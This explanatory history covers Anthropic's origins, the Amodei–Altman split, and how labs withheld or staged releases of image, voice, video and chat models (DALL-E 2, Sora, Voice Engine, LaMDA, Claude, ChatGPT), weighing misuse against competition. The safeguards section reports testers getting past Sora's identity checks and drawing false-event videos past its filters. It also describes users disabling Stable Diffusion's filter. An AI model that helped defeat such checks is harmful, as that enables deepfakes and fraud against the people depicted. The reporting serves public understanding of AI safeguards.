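Anthropic announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment, and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, contributed. According to Anthropic (2021), Dario Amodei was chief executive, Daniela Amodei was president, and the money was for computationally intensive research on making large models steerable, interpretable and robust. The founders had left OpenAI, which sold access to its large models, but they still intended to build such models themselves. In 2022, Anthropic held back its own first model from release, NDTV reports.

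### Why they left

At first, Anthropic's founders did not criticise OpenAI in public. Shevlane notes that many onlookers inferred a clash between profit and safety, usually citing the GPT-3 API as their example. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) lends this some support, reporting that two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. Daniela Amodei gave a milder explanation in a 2022 interview quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, saying the founders had wanted to bring the group together for a focused kind of research.

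In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei rejected the usual story that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation. He pointed out that his team had built GPT-3 and that he had been involved in selling it, though he recalled a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal. The question that mattered to him was "how do you do it", meaning whether a company moved towards powerful AI cautiously and honestly, and whether it meant what it said about safety or said it to attract recruits.

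By June 2026 he was blunter, telling Bloomberg that disagreements about safety would not have been enough to make him leave, since people at Anthropic disagree with him as well. He said he left because he had lost trust, and he spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty".

Altman disputes that description of his character, and at the 2026 trial he said he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, Click2Houston reported. Some of that testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, who complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her remarks make Amodei's complaint more believable, but she was not describing the 2020 split. The jury found for OpenAI, KTVU's *Live updates* reported,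 but it was ruling on Musk's claims and did not have to decide why Amodei left.

Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist*, and Berber Jin give a more personal account in a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished in March 2026. Drawing on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, they report that much of the trouble concerned Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. In 2018 Dario Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing badly. Later the Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project. Dario also felt that others received credit for his work, and was angry to learn he had been left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

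Relations broke down in the months before the API launch. Hagey and Jin describe Altman accusing the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. Altman said another executive had told him this. Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. In March 2020 Brockman wrote a review accusing her of creating bureaucracy to get her own way. At the end of the year, when Altman tried to persuade Dario Amodei to stay, Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

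The dispute could still have been partly about safety, because if a lab may build something dangerous, people need to be able to trust what its chief executive tells them. Hao writes that Anthropic's founders saw Altman's behaviour this way, and that their complaints included a lack of openness about the Microsoft deal. They saw the deal as both a commercial matter and a question of trust, so Amodei's denial and the anonymous accounts in 2021 conflict less than they appear to.

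The people who have described the split all have interests to protect. By 2024 Amodei ran a company that sold AI models and had good reason to deny that he had ever objected to selling them. By 2026 he was also competing with Altman for customers and investors. Altman's allies have an interest in making the split look like a quarrel over status. Most accounts of the private conversations, including the confrontation with Altman and the terms Amodei set for staying, come from what people recalled to reporters years later.

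Two documents from the period are more useful, though Hagey and Jin describe them without printing them in full. In November 2019 Altman emailed the board about Amodei's promotion to vice president. He promised Amodei the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and said Amodei had agreed not to denigrate projects he didn't believe in. The email confirms that credit and internal rivalry were already serious problems before OpenAI had a product.

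The other document is a long memo that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. He contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the wider dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He classed OpenAI as a market company, while his ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Amodei therefore did not oppose selling AI when he left, which he has also said since, but he thought OpenAI had the balance wrong.

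## Image, voice and video generators withheld over misuse, 2021–2026

In January 2021, a week after announcing Dario Amodei's departure, OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that made pictures from written descriptions. The lab published sample images but never opened that first version to the public. Google, Microsoft and Meta later did much the same with their own image or voice generators, and all three named misuse among the risks.

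OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 mostly by citing the risk of deception and spam. Image, voice and video generators raised the same fears, but they could also hurt a particular person whose face or voice they copied.

### Harms to particular people

A fake nude photograph of a schoolgirl humiliates her even if every classmate knows that a computer made it, whereas a false news story does most of its damage when somebody believes it. In many countries, making or owning a realistic sexual image of a child is a crime even if the image is fake. A generator can produce such images without having seen any in training, by combining what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography. Developers struggle to test for this because, in many places, a tester who produced such an image would be breaking the law.

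Voice cloning threatens anyone who relies on a voice to identify a caller. Someone who sounds like a frightened grandchild can get money before anybody checks who is calling, and some banks have used customers' voices as passwords.

A faked recording that appears the night before an election leaves a candidate little time to rebut it. Convincing fakes also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, was less worried about a fake swinging an election than about "a baseline erosion of trust", according to NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'* (2025).

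With GPT-3, OpenAI had mostly controlled what customers built and how much text they could generate. Developers of image and voice generators also had to ask whose likeness the model would copy and whether that person had agreed. They could therefore release a system but block it from producing some faces or voices.

| System and date shown | What the developer held back | Stated concerns | What happened next |
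|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI), April 2022 | Access for all but a few hundred people; sharing of realistic faces | Deceptive images, harmful content, bias | Open to all after about six months; newer models have replaced it |
| Imagen (Google), May 2022 | Code and a public demonstration | Misuse; bias and abusive material in the training data | Narrow test in November 2022, cloud customers in 2023, free public tools in February 2024 |
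| Parti (Google), June 2022 | Model, code and data | Similar to Imagen | Google never released it |
| VALL-E (Microsoft), January 2023 | Model and code | Impersonation; fooling voice identification | Microsoft never released it and kept a 2024 successor as research |
| Voicebox (Meta), June 2023 | Model and code | Misuse of generated speech | Meta never released it, but put a demonstration of a successor online that year |
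| Voice Engine (OpenAI), March 2024 | Voice cloning, except for chosen partners | Impersonation, especially in an election year | Still a limited preview a year later |
| Sora (OpenAI), February 2024 | Access for all but testers and some artists | Misinformation, hateful content, bias | Public after ten months; Sora 2 followed in September 2025, and OpenAI closed the app in April 2026 |

### DALL-E 2 and the dispute over faces

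In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, which it announced two months later. One of their main recommendations was to give the model only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI agreed, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI gave access to about 400 employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists, who could not use the model commercially. It also kept the weights private and filtered the training images.

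The red team objected more strongly to pictures of people. It found that the model drew white men by default, sexualised women and reinforced racial stereotypes, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Machine Learning Times. Maarten Sap, one of the outside testers, told WIRED that the risks were so serious that perhaps the model shouldn't generate people, or anything photorealistic. Another tester, who asked not to be named for fear of retribution, opposed releasing the model if it could generate faces.

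OpenAI imposed milder restrictions. Its model could draw people, but early users could not share realistic faces, and the system rejected uploaded photographs that contained them. Miles Brundage, then the company's head of policy research, said nobody had a foolproof answer to bias and that much of the work was "being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations".

The ban on sharing faces lasted less than three months. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* reported that OpenAI had emailed testers to say new safeguards made it safe enough to share photorealistic images of people who did not exist. The company said it could now block attempts to depict public figures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. These safeguards addressed the concern about deepfakes but did not address stereotypes.

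The preview helped somewhat with stereotypes. Early users flagged biased pictures, and OpenAI used their reports to develop and test a fix, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The technique made images of people more varied when the prompt did not specify race or gender. In the company's evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the fix. In May 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* reported that staff had also tightened the text filters after people had made three million images. That month, the company began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist.

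At that rate, OpenAI would have needed 19 years to admit a million people. Instead, it opened a paid beta that summer, which brought in more than a million people. It dropped the waitlist in September, when over 1.5 million users were making more than two million images a day, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

### Stable Diffusion and the limits of one firm's restraint

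On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London startup, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which ran on a good gaming computer. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the cost of training at about $600,000. The published software included a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off with a small change to the code, and they soon shared versions of the model tuned to make pornography. Stability filtered much of the sexual material out of the training data for its second version that November, but many users complained and kept using the first.

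In the next six weeks, OpenAI let DALL-E 2 users edit photographs of real faces again and then ended the waitlist. The company credited better detection of misuse. Given the timing, competition very likely played a part too, but OpenAI had already moved from hundreds of users to a mass beta before Stable Diffusion's public release. Another rival, Midjourney, had opened its image generator to the public in July. Stable Diffusion probably sped up a change that was already under way.

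In March 2025 OpenAI moved further from its first position by letting ChatGPT's new image generator depict public figures unless they opted out. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, argued that staff at AI labs should not decide what people may create. DALL-E 3, released in 2023, had used several layers of filters to block pictures of public figures. In a test with 500 prompts asking for them, 0.7% produced one, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*. The earlier block had worked fairly well, so the 2025 change was a policy choice.

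Google moved much more slowly. Its researchers had trained Imagen partly on a collection of web images they knew contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and gave this as a reason to keep the model private. In November 2022 Google let some people try Imagen in an experimental app, but only to design imaginary cities and dress up cartoon monsters. It did not release free public tools for making almost any picture until 21 months after announcing Imagen. The long wait suggests that Stable Diffusion had not destroyed the case for restraint in Google's view.

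Google may have lost staff by delaying Imagen's public release. Four of the model's researchers, Mohammad Norouzi, William Chan, Chitwan Saharia and Jonathan Ho, left and launched Ideogram, which released a public image generator in August 2023. But founding a startup also offers ownership and independence, so their departure is weak evidence that a quicker launch would have kept them.

OpenAI's and Google's caution made little difference to AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery once Stable Diffusion was out. Offenders favoured open models they could run at home. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 illegal. The foundation found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in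 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

A scandal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests that a large firm's restraint can still prevent much casual abuse. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Free software had been able to do this for three years, but Grok's users needed no technical skill and could post a request under a woman's own photograph. xAI then restricted the feature.

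### Cloned voices

Voice cloning followed a similar course, but the large companies held back for longer. Microsoft's VALL-E could imitate a speaker from a three-second sample, and Meta's Voicebox needed only two seconds. Both companies published papers describing their methods but did not release the trained models. Neither depended on selling cloned voices, so they lost much less by waiting than they would have by delaying a leading chatbot.

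The startup ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning tool to the public in January 2023, the same month that Microsoft described its VALL-E voice model. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were making fake recordings of celebrities reading out abuse. ElevenLabs responded by limiting the cloning feature to paying customers, whom it could trace more easily. A year later, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs' software.

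OpenAI described Voice Engine two months after that call. It had built the model in late 2022 and was already using it for the preset voices in ChatGPT, but it let only a few partners use it to clone voices, which took 15 seconds of recorded speech. Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and OpenAI watermarked the recordings. The company also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers. This was a sensible use of the delay, because a bank can change its security without knowing which company's model a fraudster will use.

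OpenAI kept its voice-cloning tool away from fraudsters by withholding it, but they could still use products that other companies sold with fewer checks. When Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no meaningful technical barrier to copying somebody without permission. Some only asked customers to tick a box confirming that they had the right to use the voice. The other two made copying harder, for example by having the speaker record a consent statement.

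### Sora

OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024 but gave it only to red teamers and a small group of artists and filmmakers. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said the company would not release anything unless it was confident about how it might affect elections. In November, with Sora still unreleased, some of the artists briefly opened it to the public in protest, complaining that OpenAI was using them for unpaid testing and publicity. OpenAI released Sora in December, a month after the US presidential election.

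Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* (2025), later warned against concluding from 2024 that fears about elections had been overblown. Adler pointed out that ChatGPT's stronger image generator arrived only after the vote and that people promptly used it for propaganda. If he is right, 2024 was quiet partly because companies had not yet released stronger generators, and it is weak evidence of how voters would cope with better fakes.

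OpenAI says it gave Sora 2 to all its staff about a week before the public release on 30 September 2025. It built a social app around the model, where users recorded their face and voice once and could then appear in videos made by themselves or friends. Early access was by invitation, but the app soon became the most downloaded on the iPhone.

Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, defended the timing on Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* podcast. He expected future versions to contain digital copies of people that would carry out tasks on their own. He said OpenAI did not want to surprise the world with such a system, so it was better to show people what was possible now and let society work out the rules. This is the usual argument for iterative deployment. It has some force with video, since viewers who have made a fake themselves have good reason to doubt the next clip they see, but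 the app also supplied millions of the fakes that society was supposed to be learning about.

Two OpenAI researchers expressed unease about the Sora app, though neither called for the company to withdraw it. John Hallman posted on X that AI-based feeds were scary and that he had felt some concern when he learned of the launch, but he thought the team had done its best to design a positive experience. Boaz Barak felt a similar mix of worry and excitement, and said it was too early to claim that Sora had avoided the pitfalls of social media and deepfakes.

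Former employees who spoke to NPR anonymously disagreed more sharply. One thought that companies competing over AI video would "bend the rules to stay competitive", and that fears of safeguards weakening over time were legitimate. A former engineer thought the launch was right for the business even if it damaged people's shared sense of reality, and said, "If OpenAI didn't release Sora, someone else would have." Meta had just released a feed of AI videos, and Google's Veo 3 could already make clips with sound. But NPR reported that personalised AI videos took off only with Sora, so the rivals' products don't show that this would have happened without it.

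Sam Altman admitted to "some trepidation" about addiction and bullying. He promised to change Sora, or discontinue it if necessary, if most users did not feel after six months that it had improved their lives. According to Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, when critics asked what a video feed had to do with curing disease, he answered that OpenAI mostly needed capital for AI that can do science, and that it was nice to make people smile and earn some money along the way.

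Two years of argument about misuse led to delays and filters for Sora, but OpenAI discontinued it because of a shortage of chips. The app used a great deal of computing power, which the company wanted for business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that access through the app and website ended on 26 April 2026 and that OpenAI would close the API on 24 September.

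### How well the safeguards worked

Sora 2 had nearly every protection that developers had worked on since DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) lists visible watermarks, hidden labels, and filters that checked the prompt, the frames and the soundtrack. Users decided who could use their likeness in a video and could withdraw permission, and the app blocked depictions of public figures who had not signed up.

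The consent rule was probably the most useful of these. Mowshowitz, who disliked almost everything else about the app, called it "highly reasonable" and found that OpenAI was mostly enforcing it in the first days. But Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, said it got past Sora's identity checks within 24 hours. The rule also did not cover the dead. Michigan Public (2025) reported that videos of Martin Luther King stealing from a shop and speeding away from police spread widely in the first three weeks, until OpenAI and his estate agreed to block them. OpenAI then let estates control the likenesses of historical figures. It had already backed down in a similar way over copyright a few days after launch, when Altman promised to ask rights holders for permission instead of waiting for them to object.

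Public Citizen, a consumer group, called this pattern reckless, and its advocate J.B. Branch accused OpenAI of "putting the pedal to the floor without regard for harms", according to Fortune (2025). Anyone who had followed deepfakes could have predicted that people would make offensive videos of famous dead people, and OpenAI could have written a rule for such videos before launch. Defenders of early release could reply that real use had exposed gaps and the company had closed them quickly, which is a fair defense when the failures were hard to predict.

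Filters detected famous faces much more reliably than false claims. In October 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 false claims and got them for 16. One showed an election official in Moldova destroying ballots. Such a clip needs no celebrity, nudity or violence, so a filter can catch it only by checking whether the event happened. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its own safety document that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

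Watermarks and labels are meant to identify AI-generated videos after they leave the app. A security executive told CyberScoop that fraudsters can easily remove the visible mark. The hidden label uses an industry standard called C2PA, which attaches a signed record of how a file was made, but it works only if platforms keep the record and show it to viewers. When the Washington Post uploaded a labelled Sora video to eight social platforms in 2025, only YouTube disclosed that it was artificial, and it did so in the description, where few people would look. Google's SynthID avoids part of this problem by hiding a signal in the picture itself, and Google had marked more than 10 billion items with it by May 2025. But a detector for Google's signal cannot identify fakes from models that don't add it.

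Political campaigns often do not disclose their use of AI in videos when the choice is left to them. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks US election advertising, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran an AI-made video in which his opponent, James Talarico, delivers a fabricated monologue on God and gender.

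Sponsors had spent $137 million on these videos, compared with less than $50,000 that the group detected in 2024. The increase does not measure deception, because the count includes harmless uses such as replacing stock footage of a handshake. The group also thinks it missed many AI ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that researchers searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and looked for signs of AI themselves. All three methods could miss an undisclosed ad with no obvious flaws, so the true share of AI ads without a disclaimer may be higher.

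The figures fit Adler's warning about 2024, but Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, gave Rogelberg another reason that AI ads were scarcer earlier: campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their own supporters will react. The project's count does not identify which companies' models made the ads, so it cannot show whether a longer delay at OpenAI or Google would have prevented any. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reported that no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI and that the state laws that do had not solved the problem by late September.

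## Chatbots kept inside Google and Anthropic, and the launch of ChatGPT, 2020–2022

When Google withheld its image generator Imagen in 2022, it had already kept a chatbot from the public for about two years. Anthropic finished training a chatbot that summer and also held it back. OpenAI had a comparable chatbot, ChatGPT, which some of its staff thought would bore people. OpenAI released it to the public on the web, free of charge, on 30 November 2022. All three chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, and all three companies knew that such systems made things up.

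### Google's Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project in about 2018. His team called it Meena, and in a 2020 paper they reported training it on 40 billion words from public social media conversations. Noam Shazeer later joined the project. He had helped develop the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most other language models. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. LaMDA could debate philosophy and improvise puns about cows and horses.

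De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would transform how people searched the internet and used computers, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. The Meena team asked to release the chatbot, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. De Freitas and Shazeer also asked Google to give outside researchers access and to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, and later asked for a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not open it to the public.

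Google had several reasons to be nervous about releasing a chatbot. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced seven AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, one of which was to build and test AI for safety. Staff remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent ethics researcher, left Google in a public dispute over a paper on the risks of systems like LaMDA. Gebru said Google had fired her, and the company denied it.

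Pichai showed LaMDA at Google's annual conference in May 2021, but only in two prerecorded conversations where it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company considered releasing a version at the 2022 conference but decided against it after his belief that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy among staff. Lemoine is not a neutral witness, because Google fired him that year for publishing his conversations with LaMDA.

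Executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which supplied most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. An error like that does a startup little harm, but Google's main business depends on people trusting its answers. A company spokesman said that Google had to be more thoughtful than smaller firms about releases, and that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day. Waiting therefore protected Google's income as well as its users. OpenAI, by contrast, had needed a product in 2020 to help pay for its research.

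De Freitas and Shazeer grew frustrated and prepared to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots could play Socrates or a psychologist. Shazeer later said they thought they would have "more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Their departure is stronger evidence than the Imagen team's exit that delay can lead researchers to leave a company, because the two men told colleagues they were leaving for that reason. Google kept LaMDA private, and its makers built something similar elsewhere. NBC Chicago reported that they rejoined Google in 2024, after their startup had reached a valuation of $1 billion.

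### The Claude that Anthropic held back

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, finished training the first version of Claude. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time, the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen, and he knew releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune. He decided against it, and Anthropic did not launch Claude until March 2023.

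On Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race and not give us enough time" to build such systems safely, according to NDTV. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he also said the company had been unsure of the model's safety properties because the technology was so new. He said the delay lasted roughly six months.

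Doubts about a model's safety justify waiting until staff have tested it enough, while the fear of starting a race justifies waiting only until somebody else starts one. Amodei told Kamath that after OpenAI's launch, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun and it could now release its own model. But Anthropic took at least three more months to do so, either because doubts about safety still mattered or because it had no product ready to sell.

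In the *Prisoner's dilemma* section of the Time profile (2024), Amodei compares the decision to the game theory problem of that name, in which two prisoners can each betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent. In Amodei's version, staying silent means holding a model back. He argues that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly, and he says he wants to change those incentives so that companies no longer face the dilemma.

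He told Kamath that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI" by holding Claude back. That assumes people would have taken to Claude as they later took to ChatGPT. They might have, but OpenAI's staff expected little interest in their own similar chatbot.

Anthropic was also less interested in products at first than its later business suggests. Ben Mann, one of its co-founders, says in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a podcast transcript, that he founded its product team and had to persuade his colleagues that Anthropic should do more than research. Mann does not date this or discuss the 2022 decision, but withholding a chatbot is a smaller sacrifice for a company that sees itself as a research lab. He makes the same commercial runway argument for products that OpenAI had made for GPT-3, and he also thinks Anthropic needs people around the world to use its models if it is to influence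 policy.

Amodei gave all these accounts in 2024 or later, when a reputation for caution helped Anthropic attract customers and recruits. But the company gave a compatible explanation in early 2023, before anyone could know how the decision would later look. It wrote that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between the model and what the public could already use had narrowed. So Anthropic was already giving its lead over public models as a reason for holding back.

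Amodei described the withheld model as a "one-time overhang". He said that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful these systems had become, while most other people could not and had no chance to get used to them.

### Two weeks in November

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing GPT-4, which it planned to release in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let people try it. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reports that in mid-November 2022 an executive gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model. The order confused some of them. ChatGPT came out 13 days later.

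ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. OpenAI staff gave a similar conversational interface to GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, and called it "Chat with GPT-3.5" until about the day before the launch. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) recounts that some staff wanted to turn it into a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, wanted to keep it general.

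Those who preferred to wait had a good case. GPT-4 was nearly ready and much more capable, so a chatbot based on it would make a better first impression. Others wanted a more polished product. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and the company had just withdrawn another system, Galactica, three days after launch because it produced false research. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference that May and attracted almost no interest.

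Roose reports that some of the executives who wanted to go ahead feared rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. They also reasoned that releasing an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. According to The Atlantic, rumours had spread inside OpenAI that its rival Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

Two members of the team, Christina Kim and Liam Fedus, gave The Verge a gentler account. They remembered a debate in which Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Sam Altman favoured an early release because they thought it important to get AI to people quickly. Both accounts can be true, since an employee outside the team would have experienced Schulman and Altman's choice as an order. But Roose's account is probably more reliable on how much competition mattered. His sources spoke about two months after the launch, anonymously and without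 the company's permission, while Kim and Fedus gave interviews two years later about what had become the company's most successful product.

The team cancelled their Thanksgiving plans. Kim said that most of the system was built but that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities, so they spent much of the two weeks on red teaming. They had also given a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives. Only about one in ten used it every day, but two startup founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw this as a sign that the chatbot might last.

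Two weeks was very short compared with the nine months OpenAI had spent releasing GPT-2. OpenAI did already know something about how the underlying model behaved, because customers had been using GPT-3.5 through the API for months. But businesses that build on an API can restrict what their own users do with it, while ChatGPT would take questions on any subject from anyone who signed up.

Doubts about launching ChatGPT continued until the night before its release. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the chatbot ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, as Mark Chen, by then the company's chief research officer, recalled in a podcast by OpenAI (2025). Chen said the decision to launch was still open that night. He thought people who work with a model every day get used to its abilities and struggle to imagine how newcomers will react to it. Nick Turley,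 the head of ChatGPT, remembered people asking whether two more weeks of training would produce a better model. He was glad they had not waited, because the feedback proved more useful.

Most of the doubts OpenAI's staff have described were about whether the chatbot was good enough. Google's executives had asked whether their own chatbot was safe and fair, and Amodei had considered how other companies would respond to a release. OpenAI's executives also considered other companies, but saw competition as a reason to hurry.

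### A "low-key research preview"

OpenAI announced ChatGPT with a blog post and a tweet from Altman. In the post, OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview and the latest step in its iterative deployment of AI systems. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, guessed what users meant instead of asking, and followed harmful instructions. It asked people to report bad outputs and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven quotes Fedus as saying, "We didn’t want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance."

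OpenAI staff called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", a phrase employees later put on laptop stickers. According to The Verge, most people who answered a company Slack poll predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and colleagues thought one suggestion of a million was wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

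The Atlantic also reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. The team had spent much of its two weeks on red teaming, but the lack of awareness among other staff suggests that the attention a launch received depended on how big people expected it to be. Turley told The Verge that if he had known how big ChatGPT would become, he "would certainly not want to ship it right before a winter holiday week".

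OpenAI could have limited sign-ups, as it had earlier that year with the waitlist for DALL-E 2, in case its forecast of demand was wrong. ChatGPT had no such limit, and its servers crashed within hours as users in Japan discovered it.

OpenAI's outside directors were apparently no better informed than its safety staff. Helen Toner, then a board member, said in a 2024 podcast interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the account in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner testified that she had seen screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised that nobody had told her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

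Toner's story supports her reasons for helping to remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, but it is specific, and she has given it under oath. "The board" in her account cannot mean every director, because Altman and Sutskever sat on it and knew about the launch. The directors who did not know were outsiders whose job was to supervise the executives. Executives might reasonably have thought that a small preview of an older model did not need the board's approval, but they could still have told the directors in advance with an email.

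### What was new that day

Staff expected so little partly because OpenAI had been selling much the same technology for months. The company finished training a model in the GPT-3.5 series in early 2022 and fine-tuned ChatGPT from it. Andrew Mayne, who hosts OpenAI's podcast and worked there at the time, recalled that the chatbot's test results looked about the same as those of the model already available. He said, "we just put the interface in here".

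To train ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies so that the model could learn which ones people preferred. The launch post compares ChatGPT with an earlier model, InstructGPT, on a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited Columbus was to visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. API customers could get some of this improvement too, through text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI added to the API the same week ChatGPT launched. VentureBeat reported that this model had also learned from human ratings, whereas the previous version had learned by copying good examples.

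For most people, the more important change was being able to use the technology at all. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI research scientist, told Fortune (2025) that users of earlier models had to build their own chat windows and "basically everything else from scratch", so many non-experts gave up. ChatGPT needed only a web browser, and OpenAI paid the running costs, which Altman put at a few cents per conversation.

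Anyone with moderate programming skills could already have misused GPT-3.5, so withholding the chat interface would have done little to stop them. It would have made more difference to people without technical skills, such as pupils who wanted an essay written for them. The launch also exposed a weakness in gradual release through an API. OpenAI had been selling language models to developers for more than two years, but most of the public had never tried one, so an overhang had built up between what the models could do and what people knew they could do.

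Other AI companies learned more about demand than about the technology from ChatGPT's launch, because Google already had LaMDA and Anthropic had Claude. They saw that huge numbers of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, and Google soon changed its plans.

### Whether news of Claude hastened the launch

Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, to avoid starting a race. If OpenAI's leaders hurried because they had heard about Claude, the rumours helped to start one anyway. In 2023 some people who follow AI safety suspected that OpenAI's staff had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, though even a proponent of the idea thought this probably didn't explain much of ChatGPT's development.

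OpenAI cannot have got the idea for a chatbot from Claude, since WebGPT dates from December 2021 and OpenAI had shown a chatbot in May 2022, before Anthropic finished training its own. News of Claude could have affected only the timing, probably by no more than a few months, because OpenAI already intended to release chatbots with GPT-4 in early 2023. Roose's sources confirm that fear of rivals was one motive for moving sooner, but they do not name Anthropic in his account. The wish for feedback and Schulman's general preference for releasing early might have been enough on their own.

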